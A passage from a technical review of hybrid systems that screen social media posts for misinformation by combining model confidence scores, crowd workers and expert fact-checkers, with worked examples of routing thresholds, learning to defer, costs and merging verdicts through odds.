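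A model's confidence can be well calibrated without reliably separating right answers from wrong ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on two sets of general questions. On TriviaQA, its calibration error was only 0.046, but a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one just 53% of the time, barely better than chance. On TruthfulQA, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.386 to 0.154, but the share of such pairs ranked correctly stayed at 79%.

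The operator can also ask a language model to state its confidence in words or numbers. This is often the only option when the provider does not reveal the model's output probabilities. According to a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), stated confidence can be more reliable than those probabilities in models trained on human feedback. But *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that stated confidence was systematically too high in fact-checking, including a calibration error of 23.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of scientific claims. A method that combined the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the error to 12.9 points.

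A more accurate model may not be better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. An operator who upgrades to a stronger model therefore has to set the threshold again.

### New topics, periods and sources

Temperature scaling assumes that the posts used to choose T resemble the posts the system will screen later. This assumption often fails on social media. According to *FakeSpotter* (2026), new events create a demand for information that nobody can yet meet, and false content that older classifiers do not cover fills the gap.

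Verma tested how well a classifier works on topics it wasn't trained on. The training articles were Reuters stories on American politics and fake articles from three subject categories. The test articles were Reuters world news and fake articles from three other categories. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.999 when training and test articles came from the same mix of topics, but only 0.26 on the new topics. There it caught nearly all the fake articles but also flagged about 77% of the real ones.

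Some of this drop came from a lower base rate, since only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before. When Verma restored the original base rate by resampling, DistilBERT's F1 was still only 0.69, while the best simple word-counting model scored 0.94. DistilBERT had evidently learned the style of its training articles more thoroughly, so its performance fell more when the style changed.

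An operator would have had no warning of the lower F1 on new topics, because the same DistilBERT model had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-back articles from the old topics. A different cutoff would have raised its F1 on the new topics to 0.80, but finding that cutoff requires labeled articles on those topics, which an operator lacks when a new topic first appears.

DistilBERT scored 0.99 on articles published after the ones it had trained on, so a later period alone did little harm. That is not very reassuring, because the dataset runs only from 2015 to early 2018 and the publishers kept their styles throughout. A new disease or a war can change the subjects, sources and vocabulary all at once.

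Classifiers did worse when the source of the text changed. Verma tested models trained on the full dataset on 1,267 PolitiFact statements, and none was as accurate as labeling every statement "real", which would have been right 56% of the time. A randomly chosen false statement got a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen true one in only 54% to 57% of pairs. The format also changed, from articles of about 400 words to statements of about 18, so not all of this failure is due to the new source.

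Other research finds the same weakness, though usually in milder form. *RoE-FND* (2026) reports that trained fake-news detectors perform markedly worse on other datasets, and *RAAR* (2026) finds that language models fine-tuned to spot misinformation tend to overfit their training datasets. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) looks for a pattern of activity inside language models that separates false claims from true ones. Patterns found on one set of short statements lost 5% to 10% of their accuracy on another, and the loss tended to be smaller in larger models.

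Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on two COVID-19 datasets, and the model classified 98% of the held-back items correctly. It also misclassified only 15 of 500 items of AI-generated misinformation from elsewhere, so it had learned more than the quirks of its own data. But it dealt with one subject, and they did not test it on live social media. Fine-tuning clearly helps when new posts resemble the training posts. *Is LLMs Hallucination Usable?* (2025) reports 94% accuracy for a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a collection of Twitter rumours, well ahead of open-source language models with no training for the task.

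### Language models on their own

Language models can judge a post without task-specific training, but recent comparisons with people are hard to interpret. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models and a panel of 18 students on posts from X. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released by August 2024. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate model at 67.2%, compared with 70.1% for the students.

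The students' narrow lead may partly reflect how they were selected, since the researchers chose these 18 from a group of 25 partly for their accuracy against the same reference labels. In another of the paper's tables, GPT-4 Turbo scores 72.1% when instructed to reason step by step, which would put it ahead of the students. The models' published scores imply that 44 of the 61 test posts were misinformation, so flagging every post would also have been right 72.1% of the time, and neither the model nor the students showed they could do better. The scores also imply that GPT-4 Turbo, when it scored 67.2%, correctly cleared only five of the 17 true posts.

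The models' stated confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy on questions about a post's content (0.72) than on questions about the poster's intent (0.33), where the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Newer models do far better on well-documented claims. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested GPT-5.4, from March 2026, on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history, medicine and common misconceptions. It got 96.8% right from memory and 97.9% with web search, a difference of one claim. Its calibration error was 0.022 without search and 0.010 with it. These results suggest that a current model can check many familiar claims without crowd workers. They are weak evidence about whether search helps with new claims, because the model judged almost all the test claims correctly from memory.

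Yang also built a version that could search the web and academic papers, run code, and answer "uncertain". It gave that answer for six claims and misjudged two of the other 89, an accuracy of 97.8%. The ordinary search version judged all 95 claims and also made two mistakes. In a hybrid system, the cautious version would have sent six claims to the crowd without reducing the number of unchecked errors. With so few claims this could be chance, but it shows why an operator should count the errors that remain after routing as well as measure accuracy on accepted posts.

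In the test on PolitiFact claims, the search models cited sources that leaned strongly liberal, judging by the politics of the people who shared them on Twitter. The newest of these models were versions of GPT-4o from March 2025. Accuracy scores don't measure this lean, so a platform that balances its crowd politically might want to check its model's sources too.

### Panels of models

Labels from several models can be combined, just as labels from several workers can. The simplest method is to require the models to agree. Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, searched for cancer misinformation in 133,813 Reddit posts and counted a post as misinformation only if GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash both flagged it.

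In an initial test of 21 models on 390 posts labeled by specialists in cancer care, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did best, with a weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 0.896. GPT-4o, almost two years older, reached 0.891, and Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 0.893. Requiring GPT-4o and Gemini to agree gave 0.896 but removed very few false alarms. The pair wrongly flagged 15.8% of the acceptable posts, compared with about 17% for each model alone.

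Agreement between the two models mattered more in the full collection, where at least one flagged 4,883 posts but both flagged only 1,730 (35%). The way the researchers picked the test posts hid this disagreement. Misinformation was rare, so they used four other models (Qwen, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) to find 200 posts that all four flagged and 200 that all four cleared. This left out the posts that models disagree about, which are the ones most worth sending to people in a hybrid system.

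The selection also happens to test a four-model panel. The specialists found misinformation in only 161 of the 400 posts, so they must have rejected at least 39 of the 200 unanimous flags, or about one in five. An operator would therefore have been wrong to treat unanimity among the models as near-certainty. Some of the rejected posts were probably borderline. The specialists' disagreements with each other were often over posts that asked about a doubtful remedy without recommending it, such as one asking whether anyone had tried an Epsom salt soak for the prostate.

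Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, used models in place of a crowd. They collected 97,696 posts from X about the 2024 American election and had six models label them: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The labels were conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, so the experiment did not measure whether models can tell true posts from false ones. Majority votes among three models decided the final labels. For comparison, Mechanical Turk workers labeled 1,000 of the posts, with three workers on each.

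Wang and colleagues estimated that labeling 1,000 posts cost $130 with one worker and $390 with three, compared with about $1.65 with a panel of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

The three-model panels matched the workers' majority labels better in some categories than in others. Their average Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.62 for conspiracy, 0.31 for speculation and 0.23 for satire. The panels found about 81% of the posts that workers had labeled as conspiracy, but only half of those labeled as satire. The workers often disagreed among themselves, so a low score does not prove that the models were wrong.

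Voting also added little over using a single model. GPT-4o alone matched the panels' average of 0.62 on conspiracy, and Llama 3.1 8B alone scored 0.37 on speculation, slightly better than any three-model panel. Five-model panels agreed with the workers slightly less than three-model panels did. Pairs of models agreed much more than pairs of workers, with an average kappa of 0.75 for conspiracy compared with 0.43. Wang and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of reliability, but models, like crowd workers, can agree because they make the same mistakes.

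## Sending only the uncertain posts to the crowd

A hybrid system uses confidence scores and agreement among models mainly to choose which posts the operator pays people to check. The usual rule, as in the Millbrook example, is to keep the classifier's label if its confidence score reaches the threshold and otherwise use the crowd's verdict.

The accuracy of such a system is a weighted average:

system accuracy = share kept × model's accuracy on kept posts + share routed × crowd's accuracy on routed posts

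If the model worked alone, only the second term would change, because the model would label the routed posts too. If the crowd worked alone, only the first term would change. Subtracting gives the hybrid's lead over each:

- Lead over the model = share routed × (crowd's accuracy − model's accuracy), both measured on the routed posts
- Lead over the crowd = share kept × (model's accuracy − crowd's accuracy), both measured on the kept posts

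Routing uncertain posts to the crowd beats using either the crowd or the model for every post only if the crowd does better on those posts and the model does better on the rest.

In the invented example of 100 posts, the classifier was right on 42 of the 50 posts scoring above 0.90 and on 33 of the other 50. If a crowd is right on 80% of both groups, a hybrid that sends it only the lower-scoring posts gets 42 + 40 = 82 right, compared with 75 for the model alone and 80 for the crowd alone. But posts that are easy for a model are often easy for people too. If the crowd is right on 90% of the high-scoring posts and still 80% of the rest, the crowd alone gets 85 right, three more than the hybrid. The hybrid would still halve the wage bill, so an operator might accept the lower accuracy.

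A crowd that is less accurate than the model overall can still help. If the crowd were 70% accurate on both the routed posts and the rest, it would classify 35 of the 50 routed posts correctly, compared with 33 for the model. Routing those posts to the crowd would therefore raise the total number classified correctly from 75 to 77.

### An experiment with fake news and satire

Shabani and Maria Sokhn tested this design in 2018, and Shabani's thesis describes the experiment in detail. The task was to tell fake news from satire in 486 online articles about American politics from 2016 and 2017. Another team had collected the articles and sorted them into 283 fake news stories and 203 satirical ones.

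The researchers trained five models on features such as word frequencies, emotional tone and how closely each headline matched its first ten Google results. They expected fake news sites to take their stories down after a while, which would leave fewer matches. A neural network was the most accurate, at 81.6%. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, two simpler classifiers, came within two percentage points. The other two models reached only about 72%, so the researchers dropped them.

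The crowd workers came from the platform Figure Eight. Five workers judged each article for two cents an answer and were given a link to the source if one was available. Workers who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right could not continue. In all, 79 people contributed.

The hybrid system kept an article's automatic label if at least two of the three remaining models agreed on it with a probability above 0.72. It sent the other 42% of articles to the crowd.

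| | Accuracy | Cost of workers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 81.6% | none | not reported |
| Crowd on every article | 84% | $78 | 29 hours |
| Hybrid | 87.2% | $34 (estimated) | 29 hours (estimated) |

The hybrid and the crowd could differ only on the 58% of articles that the models kept, so the hybrid's overall lead of 3.2 points means that the models were about 5.5 points more accurate than the crowd on those articles. By the same reasoning, the crowd was roughly 13 points more accurate than the neural network on the other 42%. Both conditions for routing therefore seem to have held.

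However, the hybrid's lead over the crowd is only about 15 of the 486 articles. With that many articles, an accuracy of 87% has a margin of error of about three points, which is nearly the whole lead, although comparing two methods on the same articles is somewhat more precise. Two researchers also reviewed each article when the collection was made and agreed on just 84.3% of them, so about 76 articles were open to dispute, five times as many as the hybrid's lead.

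The choice of settings also favored the hybrid. Shabani and Sokhn picked the threshold and the voting rule on one tenth of the articles, confirmed them on another tenth, and then included both tenths in the final test. They had also chosen the three best models using results on the full collection. This probably raised the hybrid's score only slightly because there were so few settings to try, but even a slight increase matters because its lead was 15 articles.

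The saving in money is more convincing than the saving in time. The thesis gives 29 hours for both the crowd and the hybrid, but it also estimates that the hybrid takes 1 to 1.2 hours on a tenth of the articles, which would be about 10 to 12 hours for all of them. The hybrid's 29-hour figure may have been carried over from the original crowd job. Either way, the models labeled their share of the articles almost at once, and the rest had to wait for people.

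The biggest limitation is that the collection contained no true news. A satirical report that President Obama lost a basketball game to Kobe Bryant is as untrue as a fake report that Texas has legalized marijuana, so the system had to recognize which stories were jokes. A worker who followed the link could often do that by looking at the rest of the site. Separating false reports from accurate ones is a different task, and the 87.2% result is little evidence of how well the system would do it.

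### When confidence does not find the mistakes

Routing worked on the satire articles because the models were more often right when they were confident. On political statements, a model's confidence can be almost unrelated to whether it is right. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems for Truthfulness*, Qu, Roitero and colleagues (2021) examined 159 statements from PolitiFact and RMIT ABC Fact Check, using answers that Soprano and colleagues had collected from Mechanical Turk workers. Their best model, a small network built on word vectors, was right on 64.5% of the statements, BERT on 63.5% and the crowd on 55.3%.

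Qu and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. The first was the workers' own rating of their confidence in each answer. The second was the spread of the ten workers' answers, since a crowd that agrees closely might be more reliable. For the models, they trained ten versions from different random starting points and checked how much the ten scores varied for each statement.

The models and the workers were slightly more confident when they were right, but the differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy was about the same when both were highly confident as when both were unsure.

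Qu and colleagues then simulated sending uncertain labels to a perfect fact-checker. They replaced labels with the fact-checkers' verdicts one at a time, starting with the least confident, and compared the results with replacing labels at random. Choosing by the model's confidence was no better than random choice and at some points worse. The workers' stated confidence was no better a guide. Only choosing by the spread of the workers' answers beat random choice, and only slightly. The journal version of this research is *Combining Human and Machine Confidence in Truthfulness Assessment* (2022).

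If the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is correct, choosing posts by confidence is no better than choosing them at random. Sending a random half of these statements to this crowd would give an accuracy of about 60%, halfway between the model's accuracy and the crowd's. No confidence threshold could make the combined system more accurate than the model alone.

A better signal for choosing between the model and the crowd could have improved accuracy, because each was right on many statements that the other got wrong. But the models were weak even for their time, the crowd was barely better than chance, and 159 statements are too few to detect a modest effect. The wording of the statements may also have contained few clues to whether they were true. Verma's news-trained classifiers had similar trouble with PolitiFact statements. By contrast, fake news and satire differ in style,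 so a model that relies on style can detect when a text resembles its training data.

Before hiring anyone, an operator can repeat Qu and colleagues' simulation at little cost to check whether the posts below the threshold contain more than their share of mistakes. This requires a few hundred posts with reference labels.

### Teaching the model when people will do better

A fixed threshold accounts for the model's weaknesses but not the crowd's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer. The model has low confidence on melanomas without pigment, so a threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should decide anyway. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the model should hand over cases even when it is fairly confident.

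Older methods give the model a fixed penalty for every case it passes to a human, whether or not the human judges it correctly. Madras and colleagues propose an alternative called learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the human's error on that case, so the model is trained to improve the accuracy of the whole system. The two methods are equivalent if the human is equally reliable on every case.

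In one simple version, the model scores each post from 0 (surely true) to 1 (surely false), and the system uses two thresholds. It labels posts below the lower threshold true and posts above the upper one false, and crowd workers judge the rest. The thresholds need not be symmetrical. A platform that wants to avoid accusing honest posters could accept "true" below 0.20 but require 0.97 for "false".

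Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule is when every mistake is equally bad and asking a person is free. The system should route a post when

model's highest probability ≤ probability that the human is right about this post.

This rule also determines where to set an ordinary threshold. If the crowd is right 80% of the time on every kind of post and the model is well calibrated, the threshold should be 0.80. With the 0.90 threshold in the Millbrook example, posts that the model gets right 85% of the time would go to workers who get only 80% right. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if the crowd is right on at least 90% of the posts where the model's confidence is near 0.90.

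The hard part is estimating the right-hand side. One method trains a second model to predict whether the workers will judge a post correctly, then compares its score with the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single network with an extra output for "defer". Each training example needs a post, its reference label and a person's answer, and the loss for each post is

−log(probability of the correct label) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(probability of "defer").

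The network can always reduce its loss by learning the label. It can also do so by deferring, but only when the person was right, because the second term of the loss disappears when the person was wrong. A network with limited capacity can therefore concentrate on the posts that people get wrong.

Joint training helped most when the model was simple or had little training data. On an image task with 2,000 training examples, it brought the system to 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for two separate models. The gain was smaller on the task closest to social media screening. Mozannar and Sontag took 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and simulated a human reviewer who made more mistakes on tweets in African-American English. The jointly trained system scored 92.9% and the two separate models 92.4%, compared with 89.5% for the classifier alone. For text, most of the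 benefit seems to come from estimating the reviewer's reliability rather than from joint training.

The same test showed that a combined system can be more biased than either the reviewer or the classifier alone, so checking the crowd and the model separately for bias is not enough. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates. A simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups had a gap of only 0.03. When the separate models divided the tweets between this reviewer and the classifier, the gap for the whole system was 0.449.

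Learning to defer can also become expensive. On another image task, where the simulated person's answers came from real crowd workers' labels, joint training raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%, but it also raised the share of images sent to people from about 21% to 48%. The loss did not include the price of asking a person, so training did not penalize the system for sending more images. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a cost that includes this price, with one part for the expert's mistakes and a fixed part for each consultation.

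In money terms, routing a post is worthwhile if

(crowd's chance of being right − model's confidence) × cost of a mistake > price of the crowd's verdict.

Suppose five answers cost $1 and the crowd is right 85% of the time. If a wrong label does $10 of damage, the crowd's chance of being right must exceed the classifier's by more than ten percentage points to justify the $1, so the confidence threshold drops from 0.85 to 0.75. If a wrong label does less than about $2.86 of damage, no post is worth sending, because the classifier's confidence in a choice between two labels never falls below 0.50.

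Learning to defer has not yet been convincingly tested with a real crowd judging whether posts are true. Mozannar and Sontag simulated their human reviewers, and Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data. A real system would need workers' answers on thousands of posts with reference labels, and it might need new answers whenever the workforce changed. An operator who trained a model on Mechanical Turk workers could not assume that it also described Prolific workers. Madras and colleagues are more hopeful about this, since research suggests that different people's decisions share patterns.

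### From model to crowd to expert

The framework that La Barbera and colleagues published in 2023 adds professional fact-checkers as a third stage. An earlier version, *A Hybrid Human-In-The-Loop Framework for Fact Checking* (2022), sets out the steps. The model judges each statement first and passes it to the crowd if its confidence is low. If the crowd's confidence is also low, the experts decide. Each stage is slower and more expensive than the one before but, the researchers assume, more accurate.

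Including experts adds one term to the accuracy formula. Suppose the model classifies 80% of posts with 95% accuracy, the crowd handles 18% with 85% accuracy, and experts handle the last 2% without error. The total is 0.76 + 0.153 + 0.02, or 93.3%. The experts add little to this average, so the case for using them depends on whether the posts they check are important. La Barbera and colleagues therefore want experts to check critical statements regardless of confidence scores, though they leave open how to measure importance automatically. Even 2% of a million posts is 20,000 expert checks, a heavy load for the few professional fact-checkers.

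Their design also helps catch confident mistakes, because each stage passes on a sample of its confident labels for checking. For the invented classifier, with 16% of its confident labels wrong, checking a random sample of 200 of those labels would give an estimate of the error rate to within about five percentage points. At $1 a post, a crowd could check the sample for $200. But a crowd that is right 85% of the time would disagree with about 15% of the labels even if the model had made no mistakes, so it is better to have experts check the sample.

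Verdicts from later stages then go back to the earlier ones. Experts' decisions can retrain the model and serve as examples for new workers. The model's label and explanation can also be passed on with the post, though La Barbera and colleagues warn that this might bias the workers.

All of this is a proposal. The 2022 version contains no experiment and leaves the choice of thresholds to future work. Zeng and colleagues later tested one small part of the idea, a strategy that applies the model first.

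### What a million posts would cost

The cost of routing depends on how many posts go to people, how many answers each one needs, what an answer costs and how long the post waits:

total cost = posts × [model's cost per post + share routed × (answers per post × price per answer + hours of waiting × cost of an hour's delay)]

Workers' pay is the largest expense. The table shows the cost of screening a million posts, with five answers for each post sent to the crowd. The two-cent price is what Shabani and Sokhn paid. In *Human-in-the-loop Evaluation for Early Misinformation Detection*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers 20 cents, or about $8.50 an hour, to judge whether a tweet supported a COVID-19 treatment. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 for a judgment that required a web search.

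| Price per answer | Every post to the crowd | 42% routed | 20% routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $100,000 | $42,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 cents | $1,000,000 | $420,000 | $200,000 |
| $1 | $5,000,000 | $2,100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Crowd work costs more in practice than the price per answer alone. Shabani and Sokhn paid $78 for 2,430 answers that should have cost $48.60 at two cents each, presumably because of platform fees and test questions. The model costs far less. Labeling a million posts would cost about $1,650 at the price Wang and colleagues estimated for a panel of three language models.

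SAMS, another system in Shabani's thesis, does not save on wages this way because its model uses workers' answers about every article as inputs.

Waiting for crowd workers' answers can cost a platform about as much as paying for them. If a platform values each hour without a verdict at five cents per post, an 18-hour wait, typical of Resnick and colleagues' experiment, costs 90 cents, compared with $1 for five answers at 20 cents each. Including the delay raises the total cost of sending 20% of a million posts to the crowd from $200,000 to $380,000.

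The platform also needs enough workers. Shabani and Sokhn's crowd produced about 84 answers an hour. At that pace, the million answers needed for 200,000 routed posts would take 16 months. If workers are paid 20 cents an answer and earn $8.50 an hour, each answer takes about 85 seconds, and a million answers take about 23,500 hours of work. A platform that received a million posts every day would need about 2,900 people working eight-hour shifts.

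The wait also grows as more posts are sent to the crowd, because each one lengthens the queue for the others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a post spends in the system is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), with both measured in posts per hour. If workers can handle 1,000 posts an hour and arrivals rise from 900 to 990, the average time becomes ten times longer. A small rise in the confidence threshold could have this effect on a system already close to capacity.

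*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) considers the queue for human review when routing posts. The model also learns from these reviews, so congestion delays both the verdicts and the model's improvement. The algorithm balances mistakes on unreviewed posts, mistakes from training the model on a selected sample, and delay. In practice, the threshold should fall when the queue is long, so that people review only the posts where they can help most. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) extends the problem of congested experts to language models, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) addresses when a moderation system should escalate a language model's verdict to a person.

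### Checking each claim once

These calculations assume that workers research every post from scratch. But many posts repeat the same claim, and workers don't need to research it again each time. Mendes and colleagues built a system that takes advantage of this repetition in tweets about COVID-19 treatments.

The system started with 14.7 million tweets. A language model called T5 picked out any treatments they mentioned, such as ivermectin or mouthwash, which left 1.9 million tweets. A second model judged whether each tweet's author supported the treatment. The system then grouped similar names and looked for treatments that were suddenly mentioned more often than their history would predict. Two reviewers from the research team investigated the 300 strongest trends and found 40 unapproved treatments.

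The reviewers looked at individual tweets only after researching the treatments. They scored 361 tweets that the system had marked as supporting one of the 40 treatments, and judged that about 65% broke Twitter's rules on COVID-19 misinformation. Researching a treatment took 89.7 seconds on average, but checking a tweet took only 16.1 seconds because the reviewer already knew that the treatment was unapproved.

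Mendes and colleagues extended these results to all 10,246 supporting tweets:

- Researching 300 treatments: 7.5 hours
- Checking 10,246 tweets: 45.8 hours
- Estimated violations: 6,618, or about 124 for each hour of work

If every tweet had needed the full 89.7 seconds, the same work would have taken about 255 hours and produced 26 violations an hour. By this estimate, grouping made the reviewers nearly five times as productive. They could have gone even faster by flagging every supporting tweet without reading it, but about a third of the flags would have been wrong.

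The figure of 124 was extrapolated from 361 tweets, and the reviewers were not crowd workers. They agreed only moderately about which tweets broke the rules (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54). COVID-19 treatments also suit this method unusually well, because nearly every claim has the form "X cures COVID-19", so a model only has to find the X. Rumours about an election or a war are harder to group.

The system also detected half of the misleading treatments before the earliest debunking news article that reviewers could find. When reviewers check a claim at that point, they can judge the posts that have already appeared and get a head start on later ones.

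Grouping posts by claim greatly reduces the cost of screening a million posts. Suppose the 200,000 routed posts contain 20,000 different claims, each of which needs five researched answers at $1 apiece. Those answers cost $100,000. Three workers then check whether each post makes the claim it was grouped under. At 16 seconds per check and $8.50 an hour, each check costs about four cents, which adds about $24,000. The total is about $124,000, compared with $1 million for researching each routed post separately.

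Grouping posts by claim saves money only when posts repeat claims. If each post made a different claim, grouping would cost slightly more than researching each post separately because of the extra checks. Grouping also means that one wrong verdict mislabels every post that repeats the claim. An operator could spend part of the saving on more answers for the most common claims. Twenty answers on a claim that appears in 5,000 posts cost less than half a cent per post.

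### When the model costs almost nothing

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the panel of models in the table's hybrid system would cost about $127 after a year instead of $1,650. The system's total cost would hardly change, because sending 20% of the posts to crowd workers at 20 cents an answer would still cost $200,000.

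Cheaper models matter more because they give operators another option for uncertain posts. In 2018, an operator who wanted better results than a classifier's had to pay people, and routing cut that expense by more than half. An operator can now send the uncertain posts to a stronger model with web search before paying people. One five-answer crowd verdict costs $1, which would buy about 600 verdicts from Wang and colleagues' panel. The operator could instead spend that dollar on a better model and more thorough searches, since asking the same panel 600 times would mostly repeat its mistakes.

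What counts is then the price of each mistake that the crowd corrects on balance:

price per corrected mistake = price of the crowd's verdict / (crowd's accuracy − model's accuracy, both on the routed posts)

If a crowd verdict costs $1 and the crowd is right on 80% of the routed posts while the model is right on 65%, each additional correct verdict costs $6.67. If a better model is right on 78% of those posts, that cost rises to $50. Once the model reaches 80%, paying the crowd brings no improvement, and above 80% it makes the results worse.

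Current models have probably passed that point on familiar claims. GPT-5.4 judged nearly 97% of Yang's claims correctly from memory, well above the 82% that the best recent Prolific crowd reached on PolitiFact statements, though the two sets of claims were not equally hard. The comparison is less clear for posts that a strong model classifies with low confidence. Checking some of these posts takes local knowledge or a phone call, which could give people an advantage. Others are uncertain because no good evidence exists yet, so workers searching the web would not find any either.

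An operator can measure the difference in accuracy by having the crowd and the strongest available model judge the same sample of routed posts and comparing their answers with expert labels. If exactly one of the two is right on 30% of the posts, the operator needs about 460 posts to distinguish a five-point difference from chance.

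## Merging the crowd's and the classifier's verdicts on the same post

Routing uses only one verdict per post, either the crowd's or the classifier's. When the system sends a post to the crowd, it discards the classifier's score, even if the workers are split and the score only just missed the threshold. Merging uses both verdicts, and the choice of merging rule matters when they differ. On the Millbrook post, the crowd and the classifier agreed.

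### Multiplying the odds

The standard rule works with odds, which are the probability that a post is false divided by the probability that it is true. A calibrated model that gives 70% for "false" has odds of 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the post is false / probability of the evidence if it is true)

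If a worker is right 75% of the time on both true and false posts, a "false" vote multiplies the odds that the post is false by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and a "true" vote divides them by 3. The operator can update the odds this way for each vote in turn, provided that the workers and the model make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three such workers vote two to one for "true":

2.33 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.78

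Odds of 0.78 that the post is false correspond to a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%, so the merged verdict is "true" by a small margin. The "false" vote cancels one of the two "true" votes. The remaining "true" vote comes from a worker who is right 75% of the time, so it slightly outweighs the model's 70% probability that the post is false. Averaging that 70% with the 33% of workers who voted "false" would give 52% and the opposite verdict.

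Crowd workers are rarely equally accurate on true and false posts. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the Prolific crowd's six-way verdicts, when reduced to true or false, flagged 30 of the 60 false statements and 3 of the 60 true ones. A "false" verdict from this crowd therefore multiplies the odds that a post is false by (30/60) / (3/60) = 10. A "true" verdict is weaker evidence because the crowd is so trusting, and it multiplies those odds by (30/60) / (57/60) = 0.53. If the classifier puts the probability that a post is false at 70% and this crowd answers "true", the merged odds are 1.23, or 55%, and the post still counts as false.

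A calibrated probability from the model already includes the base rate, and so does one from the crowd. Multiplying their odds counts the base rate twice, so the operator has to divide the product by the base rate's odds. Suppose 5% of posts are false, and the model and the crowd each give a post a 30% chance of being false. The merged odds are 0.43 × 0.43 / 0.053 = 3.5, or a probability of 78%, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 30%. Each estimate is six times the base rate, and two independent warnings that strong are enough to flag the post.

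Merging does not improve on ideal routing when the crowd delivers only a final verdict and is right equally often on every kind of post. Under the odds rule, a crowd that disagrees with the model then overturns its label only if the crowd's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag's routing rule has the same condition, so merging would produce the same labels as ideal routing and waste money on crowd verdicts that cannot change them.

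The weight given to the crowd's verdict should depend on how the votes split. With five independent workers who are each right 75% of the time, a three-to-two vote multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 3, a four-to-one vote by 27 and a unanimous vote by 243. If the classifier gives its label a 90% probability, the odds are 9 to 1, so the label should be kept when the workers vote three to two against it but not when they vote four to one.

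### When the sources share mistakes

These factors are far too large if the workers make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, a misleading search result fools every worker on one post in five. The average worker is right 75% of the time, but all five are right together on 58% of posts and wrong together on 20%. A unanimous vote should therefore change the odds by a factor of only 2.9, about as much as the vote of one independent worker.

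If the model gives a 90% probability of "false" and all five workers answer "true", the rule for independent votes puts the probability of "false" at less than 4%. Because the workers share mistakes, the correct figure is 76%, assuming that the misleading search result does not affect the model.

The same web page may well mislead both the workers and a model that searches the web. The table shows what happens when a model and a crowd are each right on 720 of 900 posts. In the right-hand column, 90 of the posts mislead both, and their mistakes on the other 810 are independent.

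| | All mistakes independent | 90 posts fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 576 | 640 |
| Only one right | 288 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 36 | 100 |
| Share right when they agree | 94% | 86% |

An operator who assumed that the crowd and the classifier make errors independently would report 94% confidence in the labels on which they agree. Because they share some mistakes, 14% of those labels are wrong, more than twice the expected 6%.

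Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, measure this kind of overlap with Yule's Q:

Q = (both right × both wrong − only A right × only B right) / (both right × both wrong + only A right × only B right)

Q is 0 when mistakes are independent and 1 at most. It is 0 for the left-hand column and 0.82 for the right-hand one.

The simplest remedy is to take a few hundred posts with reference labels and count how often a post is false for each combination of verdicts, such as model "false" and crowd "true". This requires no assumption about independence. If the evidence is too detailed for a small table, a logistic regression can estimate how much weight to give the logarithm of each source's odds. Giving the crowd a weight of one half is the same as taking the square root of its factor, which would reduce 243 to about 16.

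### Ten workers and three small models

Zeng and colleagues had answers from ten Prolific workers and labels from three fine-tuned models for each of their 120 PolitiFact statements. They merged the answers and labels in seven ways, of which four were standard (a majority vote, a vote weighted by confidence, the mean and the median) and three were new.

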